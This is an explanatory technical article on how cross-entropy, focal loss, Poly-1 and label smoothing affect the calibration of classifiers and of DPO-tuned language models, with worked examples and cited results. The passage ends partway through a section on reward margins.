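# How loss terms that reshape confidence affect the calibration of preference-tuned models

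## Calibration, preference tuning and the losses involved

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. When a calibrated model assigns a probability of 80% to each answer in a large set, about 80% of them are right. A model is overconfident when its probabilities are higher than its accuracy, and people who act on its output take larger risks than they would expect from those probabilities.

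Preference tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns which responses people prefer. A human or machine annotator compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as preferred, and the model trains on many thousands of these pairs. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the labels. The usual loss for preference pairs is a form of cross-entropy, which most image classifiers also use. Focal loss, Poly-1 loss and label smoothing alter cross-entropy in ways that make a classifier more or less confident. Researchers have also added them to preference tuning, where their effect on calibration is harder to establish, partly because a tuned language model has more than one kind of confidence.

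### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by an equation:

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Confidence here is the probability that the network gives to the class it picks. No finite test set can check the equation directly, since hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual way round this is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. Here is a made-up classifier after 100 predictions:

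| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.00 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.10

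The ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal and an overconfident one below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few examples.

The ECE also depends on where the bins lie. Suppose one bin holds 20 predictions at 0.75, of which 19 are right, and 20 at 0.85, of which 13 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although both groups are off by 0.20. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can cancel in this way. Narrower bins would expose these errors, but they hold fewer predictions, so their accuracies are noisier. *Mitigating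 Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample size. Replacing binning with smoothing does not remove the difficulty. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator of the squared version of the error can be consistent on finite samples without assumptions about the data.

The effect of binning on ECE varies. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed the ECE of the numerical confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated in its answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The model's stated confidence clustered at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary moved many predictions into a different bin. By contrast, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026),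 which studied models that label every pixel of an image, found only small changes between 20 and 50 bins for most methods, and the methods kept the same ranking. Comparing two losses on the same large test set with the same bins is therefore fairly safe, but a small difference between two papers that bin differently means little.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A prediction at 0.9 therefore contributes 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) gives the multiclass version, which sums over all classes and is twice as large when there are two. If every prediction in the table equals its bin's average, the classifier scores 0.198. Correcting the three confidence levels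 to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.82 would lower the score only to 0.185, because most of it reflects the uncertainty that remains in the cases. A model can also lower its Brier score by becoming more accurate while its calibration stays as poor as before. The ECE does not reward accuracy. A forecaster who gives 50% to every toss of a fair coin has an ECE of zero, even though the forecasts give no information about how any particular toss will land.

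### Cross-entropy, overconfidence and temperature scaling

Cross-entropy, also called negative log-likelihood, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9, 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01.

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, illustrate this with an input that occurs 100 times in the training data, 80 times with a positive label and 20 times with a negative one. The average loss is 0.500 if the model reports a 0.8 probability of a positive label, 0.526 if it reports 0.7, and 0.545 if it reports 0.9.

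Networks trained on cross-entropy become overconfident because each training input usually appears only once, with one label, and a large network can fit every label. After the network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its probabilities for those labels from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. It still makes mistakes on new data, so probabilities that high are too high there.

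Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network was overfitting on cross-entropy, so its accuracy improved as its calibration worsened. Among the fully trained networks they compared, a standard 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, while LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had 4.9% but was much less accurate. They link the problem to larger networks and weaker regularisation but don't claim that either causes it.

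Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct miscalibration. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of one class is the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is that class's logit minus the other's. Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number T, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. If z = 2.2, the probability is 0.90; with T = 2 it falls to 0.75. Accuracy doesn't change because the order of the classes stays the same.

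For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, this single temperature cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and fitting it takes a fraction of a second. A new loss meant to improve calibration should therefore be compared with temperature scaling. However, Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. If they don't, a temperature fitted to the held-out data may not suit the test data.

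### Preference pairs as a classification problem

The link between human choices and probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score, or reward, and takes the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by e^(r₁) gives the second form. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

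A reward model is a network that learns these scores from data. Developers usually build one by adding a small layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives its loss by maximum likelihood: one looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising

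reward-model loss = −log σ(reward margin)

where the reward margin is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. In the classic procedure, a second stage then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-reward responses. A penalty, weighted by a number β, keeps it close to a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of that second stage. The best language model π multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales, dividing by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

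r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels in the margin. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, what remains is

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

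Suppose tuning has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 relative to the reference model and lowered that of the rejected response by 6. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the model's probability that the preferred response is better is 0.73. With a larger β, a smaller departure from the reference model gives the same margin.

Both losses are binary cross-entropy with the reward margin as the logit. For two responses in any order, with rewards r₁ and r₂, let the label be 1 if annotators preferred the first and 0 if they preferred the second. A two-class classifier with logit z has loss −log σ(z) when the label is 1 and −log(1 − σ(z)), which equals −log σ(−z), when it is 0. With z = r₁ − r₂, these become −log σ(r₁ − r₂) and −log σ(r₂ − r₁), so the loss is always −log σ(preferred reward minus rejected reward). The two methods differ only in where the rewards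 come from.

Any classification loss that is a function of p can therefore be used in preference tuning, with σ(margin) in place of p. Temperature scaling can be used too. Dividing a finished DPO model's margins by T gives the same probabilities as computing them with β/T, and does not change the text the model writes.

Preference labels are less certain than most labels on photographs. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates from earlier work of 76% for summaries and 73% for general instructions. If 80 out of 100 annotators would choose the response labelled as preferred, the agreement rate η is 0.8, and a calibrated model would assign that response a probability of 0.8. A model that assigns it 0.99 ranks the pair correctly but is overconfident.

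### Focal loss, Poly-1 and label smoothing

Focal loss was designed for object detection, where a detector checks around 100,000 places in an image and nearly all are empty. These easy cases can dominate the loss. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) reduces their contribution by multiplying cross-entropy by (1−p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class. With γ = 2, an example at p = 0.9 contributes a hundred times less than it would under cross-entropy. Unlike cross-entropy, focal loss is not proper, meaning that the probability that minimises it generally differs from the true one.

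Leng, Tan and colleagues (2022) introduced Poly-1 loss in *PolyLoss*. They wrote cross-entropy as an infinite sum, −log p = (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …, and changed the weight of the first term from 1 to 1 + ε. They presented the loss as a way to improve image classification and detection with one extra parameter to tune.

Label smoothing changes the training labels but keeps the same loss function. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it as equivalent to occasionally replacing the true label with a randomly drawn one. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) writes the smoothed version of a label y as (1−α)y + α/K, where K is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. With two classes and α = 0.2, the targets 1 and 0 become 0.9 and 0.1.

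| Loss | Formula for a preference pair, with p = σ(margin) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p |
| Focal loss | −(1−p)^γ log p |
| Poly-1 loss | −log p + ε(1−p) |
| Label smoothing | −(1−α/2) log p − (α/2) log(1−p) |

### What "confidence" refers to in a tuned model

The p in these formulas is the preference probability, the sigmoid of the reward margin, and it concerns what annotators will choose. A language model also has an answer probability, the probability it gives to an answer such as option B of a multiple-choice question, which concerns whether the answer is correct. A third measure is stated confidence, which the model expresses in words or as a number in its reply. An ordinary reward model has only a preference probability, but a model tuned with DPO has all three, and they can differ widely.

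Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers three options, Sydney (A), Canberra (B) and Melbourne (C). Before tuning, the model gives B a probability of 0.60 and A 0.30. After DPO with β = 0.1, it gives B 0.70 and A 0.20, and its reply says it is 95% sure of Canberra. Its answer probability is therefore 0.70 and its stated confidence is 0.95. Its preference probability for the bare response "B" over the bare response "A" is 0.51, which is the sigmoid of the DPO margin, 0.1 × [log(0.70/0.60) − log(0.20/0.30)] = 0.056.

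Suppose the model is right on 70% of the questions where it reports these numbers, and nine in ten annotators prefer the correct letter. Its answer probability is then calibrated, its stated confidence is 25 points too high, and its preference probability is much too low. We can interpret an ECE for this model only if we know which of the three it describes. A term added to the DPO loss acts directly on the preference probability and changes the answer probability and stated confidence only indirectly.

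Preference datasets mark the preferred response in each pair. If one computes the ECE of preference probabilities using only the probability of that response, every prediction above 0.5 counts as correct. To avoid this, Shen and colleagues enter each pair twice, once in each order, with the label 1 for one order and 0 for the other. This gives the same overall ECE as using the larger of the two probabilities as the confidence, but the reliability diagram covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

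### Other meanings of "calibrated"

In learning theory, a loss is "classification-calibrated" if minimising it recovers the best possible classifier. This is much weaker than properness. If the true probability of a class is 0.8 and the loss is lowest at 0.55, a two-class classifier still picks the right class, because both numbers are above 0.5, but the probability it reports is 0.25 too low. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that focal loss is classification-calibrated but not strictly proper, so minimising it recovers the best classifier but not necessarily the true probabilities.

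Work on preference tuning also uses "calibration" for the scale of rewards. DPO depends only on the difference between two rewards, so both can fall as long as the rejected response's reward falls faster. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports this on the preference dataset UltraFeedback, where the reward of the preferred responses dropped below zero during training. The paper adds a squared penalty that pulls the log-probability ratio of the preferred response towards 1/(2β) and that of the rejected one towards −1/(2β). It calls rewards on the intended scale "calibrated" and distinguishes this from the calibration of confidence. Rewards can be calibrated in this sense when confidence is not. A model that hit both targets exactly would have a DPO margin of 1 on every pair, and so a preference probability of 0.73, whether the annotators were unanimous or evenly split.

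## Theory for classifiers: the probability each loss asks for

A loss affects a classifier's confidence through its minimum and its gradient. The minimum is the predicted probability that gives the lowest average loss for each kind of input. The gradient determines how strongly each training step raises the probability of the correct label. The minimum is easier to analyse, and with two classes a few lines of algebra give it for focal loss, Poly-1 and label smoothing. However, large networks rarely reach it, and researchers disagree about how much it explains.

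### Where each loss has its minimum

Take again Komisarenko and Kull's input with 80 positive labels and 20 negative ones. Let η be the true probability of a positive label, here 0.8, and let q be the probability of a positive label that the classifier reports. The loss formulas use p, the probability of the correct label, which equals q in the 80 positive cases and 1 − q in the 20 negative ones. So

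average loss = η × loss(q) + (1 − η) × loss(1 − q)

For cross-entropy, the derivative of this average with respect to q is (q − η) / (q(1 − q)). Cross-entropy is proper because this derivative is zero only at q = η, which puts the minimum at the true probability for every input (0.80 here).

Label smoothing moves the minimum of the loss to the average target. For a class with true probability 0.8 and smoothed targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the minimum is at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

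Focal loss with γ = 2 multiplies cross-entropy by (1−p)², where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If 80% of cases are positive and the classifier reports a probability q = 0.8 for the positive label, this factor is 0.04 for positive cases and 0.64 for negative ones. The positive cases then have a combined weight of 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, against 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.128 for the negative ones, so the classifier can lower its average loss by reporting a lower q. The loss falls from 0.213 at q = 0.8 to a minimum of 0.130 at q = 0.627, found numerically; Komisarenko and Kull give "around 0.62". With γ = 1 the minimum is at q = 0.69, and with γ = 3 it is at q = 0.59.

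Poly-1 loss has a simpler solution than focal loss. The derivation below does not come from Leng and colleagues' paper, but it needs only their formula. The average loss is

−η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q) + ε[η(1 − q) + (1 − η)q]

The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy, with the derivative already given. The bracket is a straight line in q with slope −(2η − 1). Setting the whole derivative to zero gives

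(q − η) / (q(1 − q)) − ε(2η − 1) = 0

q − η = ε(2η − 1) q(1 − q)

When η = 0.8 and ε = 1, this becomes 0.6q² + 0.4q − 0.8 = 0, whose positive root is 0.87. When ε = −1, it becomes 0.6q² − 1.6q + 0.8 = 0, whose root between 0 and 1 is 0.67. Each case has only one minimum because the added term is linear in q, so the loss has the same second derivative as cross-entropy, which is always positive.

The same equations give the minimum for other inputs:

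| True probability | Cross-entropy | Focal, γ = 2 | Label smoothing, 0.9/0.1 | Poly-1, ε = 1 | Poly-1, ε = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row matters most for large networks, which can treat every label as certain. In that case, only label smoothing is minimized at a predicted probability below 1. Focal loss lowers confidence more than label smoothing does when the true probability is 0.99, but like cross-entropy, it is minimized at 1 when the label is certain.

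Large negative values of ε are risky because, below −1, the loss for a label that is certain is lowest at a predicted probability of 1/|ε| instead of 1. With ε = −1.5, a classifier would minimize its loss by predicting 0.67 for an input that is always positive. At ε = −2 the minimum is at 0.5 whatever the true probability, and below −2 the classifier would choose the less likely class. Leng and colleagues kept ε at −1 or above.

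### How the polynomial expansion relates the two losses

Leng and colleagues expand focal loss in the same powers of 1 − p as cross-entropy, which shows how it differs from Poly-1:

focal loss = (1−p)^(1+γ) + (1−p)^(2+γ)/2 + (1−p)^(3+γ)/3 + …

Poly-1 loss = (1+ε)(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …

Focal loss raises every exponent in cross-entropy by γ, while Poly-1 changes only the first coefficient.

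The first term matters because its gradient stays constant as p approaches 1, while the gradients of the other terms vanish. The slope of cross-entropy, with the sign reversed, is 1 + (1−p) + (1−p)² + …, where the leading 1 comes from the first term. At p = 0.9 the sum is 1.11, so the first term supplies most of the remaining gradient on examples that the network already classifies correctly. When Leng and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the first term supplied more than half of the gradient during the last 65% of training steps.

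The slope of focal loss has no constant term, and its first term is (1+γ)(1−p)^γ. In Poly-1 the constant is 1 + ε, so setting ε = −1 removes it. Leng and colleagues note that this setting resembles focal loss with γ = 1, and in the running example the minima are close, at 0.67 for Poly-1 and 0.69 for focal loss. A positive ε makes the constant larger and keeps pushing confidence up.

Their experiments confirm the direction. On a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, ε = 1 raised the average probability of the correct class and ε = −1 lowered it. Accuracy was best with ε = 2 on that dataset and with ε = −1 in an object detector whose original predictions were too confident. They reported accuracy and average probabilities but not calibration error. Higher confidence improves calibration only if the model was underconfident.

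### Recovering the true probability

An improper loss shifts the reported probability but preserves the information in it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that the probabilities that minimize focal loss always rank the classes in the same order as the true probabilities, so focal loss still yields the best classifier. With two classes and any positive γ, the minimizing probabilities are underconfident unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

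Because they know exactly how far focal loss shifts each probability, they can undo the shift. For a reported probability v, let

h(v) = v / [(1−v)^γ − γ(1−v)^(γ−1) v log v]

The true probability of a class is h(v) for that class divided by the sum of h(v) over all classes. In the running example, h(0.627) is 1.754 and h(0.373) is 0.437, so the class with v = 0.627 has a true probability of 1.754 / (1.754 + 0.437) = 0.80. Unlike temperature scaling, the formula has no parameter to fit and needs no held-out data.

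The other losses allow the same correction. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the true probability is (q − 0.1)/0.8. Rearranging the Poly-1 equation gives

η = [q + εq(1 − q)] / [1 + 2εq(1 − q)]

which returns 0.80 for q = 0.667 and ε = −1.

All of these formulas assume that the network has reached the minimum. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, studied networks that nearly had. They trained them to detect pneumonia on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which showed it. Rare cases like these are often given more weight in the loss. With a weight of 0.99 on the positive cases and 0.01 on the rest, the minimum for an input with a true probability of 0.5 is at 0.99. The networks' probabilities were badly calibrated, but they lay close to the curve derived from the weighted loss, and inverting that curve made them calibrated, so the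 miscalibration came from minimising the loss well. Caplin and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks, which reduces overconfidence from other sources and probably improved the formula's fit.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues' formula improved the calibration of image classifiers on SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers, but worsened it on CIFAR-10, which has fewer training images. It also helped less as they made the network larger or reduced the data. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks had overfitted the labels and never reached the minimum that the formula assumes. These networks' probabilities were already too high, so correcting for underconfidence made their calibration worse.

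With more than two classes, focal loss doesn't always lower confidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed that the minimum can be overconfident when even the likeliest class has a small probability. They demonstrated this with 1,000 classes and found cases with as few as five. Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026), in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy*, proved that the minimum is always unique, equals the true distribution only when γ = 0 or all the classes are equally likely, and approaches a uniform distribution as γ grows. They also found that focal loss can make very small probabilities smaller still. For example, with γ = 2, five equally common classes and a sixth with a true probability of 0.0010, the minimum gives the sixth class about 0.0009. They proved that this cannot happen with two classes, so for a preference pair, focal loss always moves the minimum towards 0.5.

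### Focal loss as a built-in temperature

Komisarenko and Kull used the same formula to prove that focal loss is equivalent to a proper loss applied after a fixed layer that raises confidence. When the network outputs 0.63 during training, the layer turns this into 0.80, and the proper loss compares 0.80 with the labels. The layer is absent when the model is used, so the user sees 0.63. Writing focal loss this way doesn't change its value or gradients.

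They call the layer the focal calibration map. With two classes it is almost the same as temperature scaling with a temperature below 1. For each γ, the closest temperature reproduced the map to within about 0.001 in probability, and across values of γ these temperatures followed the line

1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85

They also proved that the map always lies between two temperature curves, with 1/T = γ + 1 and 1/T = γ + 1 − log(γ+1)/2. For γ = 2, these values of 1/T are 3 and 2.45. In the running example, the logit of 0.80 is 1.386 and that of 0.627 is 0.518, so their ratio is 2.68, which is between the two values. The fitted line gives 2.75, and dividing 1.386 by 2.75 gives a logit that corresponds to a probability of 0.62.

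This nearly exact match holds only for two classes. With three classes, the closest line is 1/T ≈ 0.64γ + 0.91, and the largest discrepancy reaches 8 percentage points at γ = 9. With four classes, the line is even shallower, at 1/T ≈ 0.47γ + 0.85. In a three-class simulation where Charoenphakdee and colleagues knew the true probabilities, temperature scaling left much of the error from focal loss, while their formula removed almost all of it.

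So for a two-class model, choosing γ is much like choosing a temperature before training. The main difference is that γ also changes the gradients, and therefore what the network learns, while a temperature fitted after training only rescales the network's output.

### Offsetting the generalisation gap

In practice, focal loss often improves the calibration of two-class models, most likely because networks are overconfident on new data. If networks reached the minimum of the loss on new data, focal loss could only harm these models' calibration.

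Properness does not guarantee calibration, because it describes a minimum over all possible predictions and a real network can produce only some of them. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) showed in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model is close to calibrated if and only if no smooth adjustment of its predictions would lower a proper loss by much. This condition is weaker than reaching the minimum, and a well-trained network plausibly meets it on its training data. The network doesn't meet it on new data if dividing its logits by 2 lowers the cross-entropy there considerably.

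*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) found the same split in experiments. Networks were often well calibrated on their training data throughout training, and their calibration deteriorated on test data by no more than the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. The paper also describes the extreme case in which a network trains on cross-entropy indefinitely and fits every label. The network's confidence then approaches 1 on every input, and its ECE on test data approaches its error rate.

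Komisarenko and Kull argue that focal loss offsets this deterioration. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 on held-out data. The focal calibration map for commonly used values of γ resembles a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5. If a network trained with focal loss gains the same amount of confidence between training and test data, the two temperatures multiply to about 1, and the network needs no further correction.

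On this account, the best γ depends on the size of the gap. For two classes, a γ of about 1.2 would offset a temperature of 2, and a γ of about 1.7 would offset a temperature of 2.5. With no gap, the best γ is 0. For example, a network that would correctly report 0.80 under cross-entropy would report 0.63 under focal loss with γ = 2, making it 17 points underconfident.

The evidence mostly fits the theory. On CIFAR-10, Komisarenko and Kull found that the best temperature fell from 1.59 with cross-entropy to 1.05 with γ = 1, 0.75 with γ = 3 and 0.49 with γ = 7. On the same dataset, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that the best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one. With only a tenth of the training data, the best γ for the 110-layer network rose to 3. Larger networks and smaller datasets usually mean a wider gap, so the theory predicts this order.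 On 30 other datasets, they found that cross-entropy was usually better.

A two-class example allows a more exact check. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a text classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative. With cross-entropy, the best temperature was 1.8. Komisarenko and Kull's line gives 1/T = 3.7 for γ = 3, which predicts a best temperature of 1.8/3.7 = 0.49 after training with focal loss. The measured value was 0.5. Focal loss overcorrected the classifier's overconfidence, and the ECE before temperature scaling was more than double that with cross-entropy. This is one classifier on one dataset, and the close agreement may be partly luck, but it is the nearest case here to a preference pair.

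This account applies when a network averages over similar inputs with different labels, because focal loss then reaches its minimum on the training data at a lower probability than cross-entropy does. When the network fits each label separately, both losses have their minimum at p = 1, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, so some other mechanism must keep the network trained with focal loss less confident.

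### Smaller gradients

Mukhoti and colleagues propose such a mechanism. A network can keep lowering cross-entropy by enlarging its weights, which makes all its logits larger, including those behind its mistakes. Focal loss weakens this incentive. Its gradient equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1−p)^γ − γp(1−p)^(γ−1) log p

With γ = 2, this factor is 1.15 at p = 0.2, 0.60 at p = 0.5 and 0.03 at p = 0.9, so focal loss speeds up learning on examples the network gets badly wrong and almost stops it on those it gets confidently right. The corresponding factor for Poly-1 loss is 1 + εp, which at p = 0.9 equals 1.9 for ε = 1 and 0.1 for ε = −1.

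A simplified calculation shows how much this matters for a label the network can fit perfectly. Suppose training raises a single logit z directly, starting from zero. Under cross-entropy, z grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. Under focal loss, it grows about 1/(γ+1) times as fast on that logarithmic scale. By the time cross-entropy has raised p to 0.999, focal loss with γ = 2 has raised it to about 0.95. Both losses have their minimum at p = 1, but stopping at the same time leaves the logits in nearly the ratio that the focal calibration map would give. In this idealised case, that removes most of the difficulty with Komisarenko and Kull's account. It also implies that a network trained with focal loss for long enough would become overconfident too.

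When Mukhoti and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the last layer's weights were at first larger with focal loss than with cross-entropy. The order reversed between the 150th and 250th passes through the data, around when the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. That timing supports the explanation but doesn't show that the weights caused the change in calibration.

Their simpler demonstration is less convincing. They trained a two-weight model on points from two classes after flipping 10% of the labels at random. Both losses gave the same boundary between the classes, but the cross-entropy model was nearly always more than 90% confident when it was wrong. However, with 10% of the labels flipped, the right confidence for any point far from the boundary is about 90%, even if its label is wrong. Lower confidence on these mistakes is therefore not evidence of better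 calibration.

Mukhoti and colleagues also predicted that training would fail at γ = 7 or above, because the gradient almost vanishes once p reaches about 0.5. But Komisarenko and Kull trained networks with γ = 7, and accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.6% to 76.3% on CIFAR-100.

### The entropy bound

Mukhoti and colleagues give another explanation based on entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With two classes, it is highest at 50/50 and zero when one class has all the probability. They start from Bernoulli's inequality, by which (1−p)^γ is at least 1 − γp when γ is 1 or more. Multiplying both sides by −log p gives

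focal loss ≥ −log p + γ p log p

The first term on the right is cross-entropy. The second is −γ times the correct class's share of the entropy, −p log p. Applying the same step to every class and loosening the bound slightly gives

focal loss ≥ cross-entropy − γ × entropy

They conclude that training with focal loss resembles training with cross-entropy plus a bonus for spreading probability out, and that this bonus prevents overconfidence.

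In the 80% example with γ = 2, the bound, cross-entropy minus twice the entropy, is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.60, close to the 0.63 that minimizes focal loss itself. Mukhoti and colleagues found that their focal-loss networks' predictions had slightly higher entropy on the test images they misclassified.

When the label is certain, however, the bound is misleading. Focal loss keeps falling until p = 1, but with γ = 2 the right-hand side of the first inequality has its minimum at p = 0.73, which suggests that focal loss would hold the network there. The two minima can differ because the inequality guarantees only that focal loss is never lower than the right-hand side. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also object that an entropy bonus always spreads probability out, so it cannot explain the overconfidence they proved possible with many classes. The entropy bonus describes the direction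 of the effect in most cases but does not determine its size.

### Curvature

Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, suggest that focal loss works by reducing the curvature of the loss surface, which is how sharply the loss changes as the network's weights change. In their expansion of focal loss around a trained network, the curvature term has an extra factor of (1−p)^γ, so a larger γ means a flatter surface. The link from flatness to calibration is their conjecture. The expansion alone can't establish it, because halving any loss also halves its curvature without moving its minimum.

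In their experiments on CIFAR-100, curvature fell steadily as γ rose in every type of network they tried. But the ECE was lowest at a γ of about 3 or 4 in most networks, and about 10 in a vision transformer, then rose again. Lower curvature therefore does not always mean better calibration. The offset account explains the turning point more directly, as the point beyond which the network becomes underconfident.

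Kimura and Naganuma also penalised curvature directly while training a two-layer network with cross-entropy, and its ECE fell as they strengthened the penalty. This is better evidence for the conjecture because it doesn't involve focal loss, but they ran the test only on a small network. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) weakens the case for larger networks, reporting that curvature and calibration moved together on training data but less consistently on test data. With the Muon optimiser, ECE fell almost to zero on training data but stayed high on test data. Curvature may influence how a network becomes calibrated on its training data, but focal loss is claimed to improve calibration on new data.

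### A loss with the opposite weighting

Inverse focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1+p)^γ, so confident examples count more instead of less. With γ = 2, its minimum in the running example is at about 0.95, far above the true probability of 0.80. But *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which inverse focal loss improved calibration in certain settings. None of the explanations above predicts this, since a loss that raises confidence should worsen an overconfident network's calibration.

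The answer may depend on whether calibration is measured before or after temperature scaling. Zhou and colleagues cite an argument from proponents of inverse focal loss that focal loss suppresses information about which examples are difficult, leaving less for a later correction to use. Temperature scaling can lower confidence on all inputs, but it cannot restore a distinction between easy and hard inputs that the network has lost. On this view, focal loss could give better probabilities straight after training and worse ones after temperature scaling. We cannot tell which effect is larger from the location of the loss's minimum, so experiments need to report calibration both before and after temperature scaling.

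## Theory for preference pairs: what the terms do to reward margins

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses and 80% prefer the first. Training a reward model or running DPO on this pair is the same problem as training a two-class classifier on an input that is positive 80% of the time, so the minima worked out above apply here too. In DPO, the reward margin is computed from the language model's own log-probabilities, so the location of the minimum also determines how far the model moves from the reference model. Unless a source is named, the numbers below are calculated from the published formulas.

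### From agreement rate to margin

Let q be the preference probability of the first response. Each label in its favour pushes the margin up, and each label against it pushes the margin down. The strength of the push is the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, with the sign reversed. Call this the gradient weight w(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the label in question. Training settles where the pushes balance:

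η × w(q) = (1 − η) × w(1 − q)

For DPO, w(p) = 1 − p, which gives q = η. This is consistent with *DPO Unchained* (2025), which describes the loss as strictly proper. With η = 0.8, the margin is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

The margin is β times the log-ratio difference, which is the change in the first response's log-probability since the start of tuning minus the change in the second's. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.39 needs a difference of 13.9 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the same optimum in terms of odds:

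tuned odds = reference odds × (η / (1 − η))^(1/β)

Here, an 80% preference multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by 4^10, or about a million, compared with the reference model.

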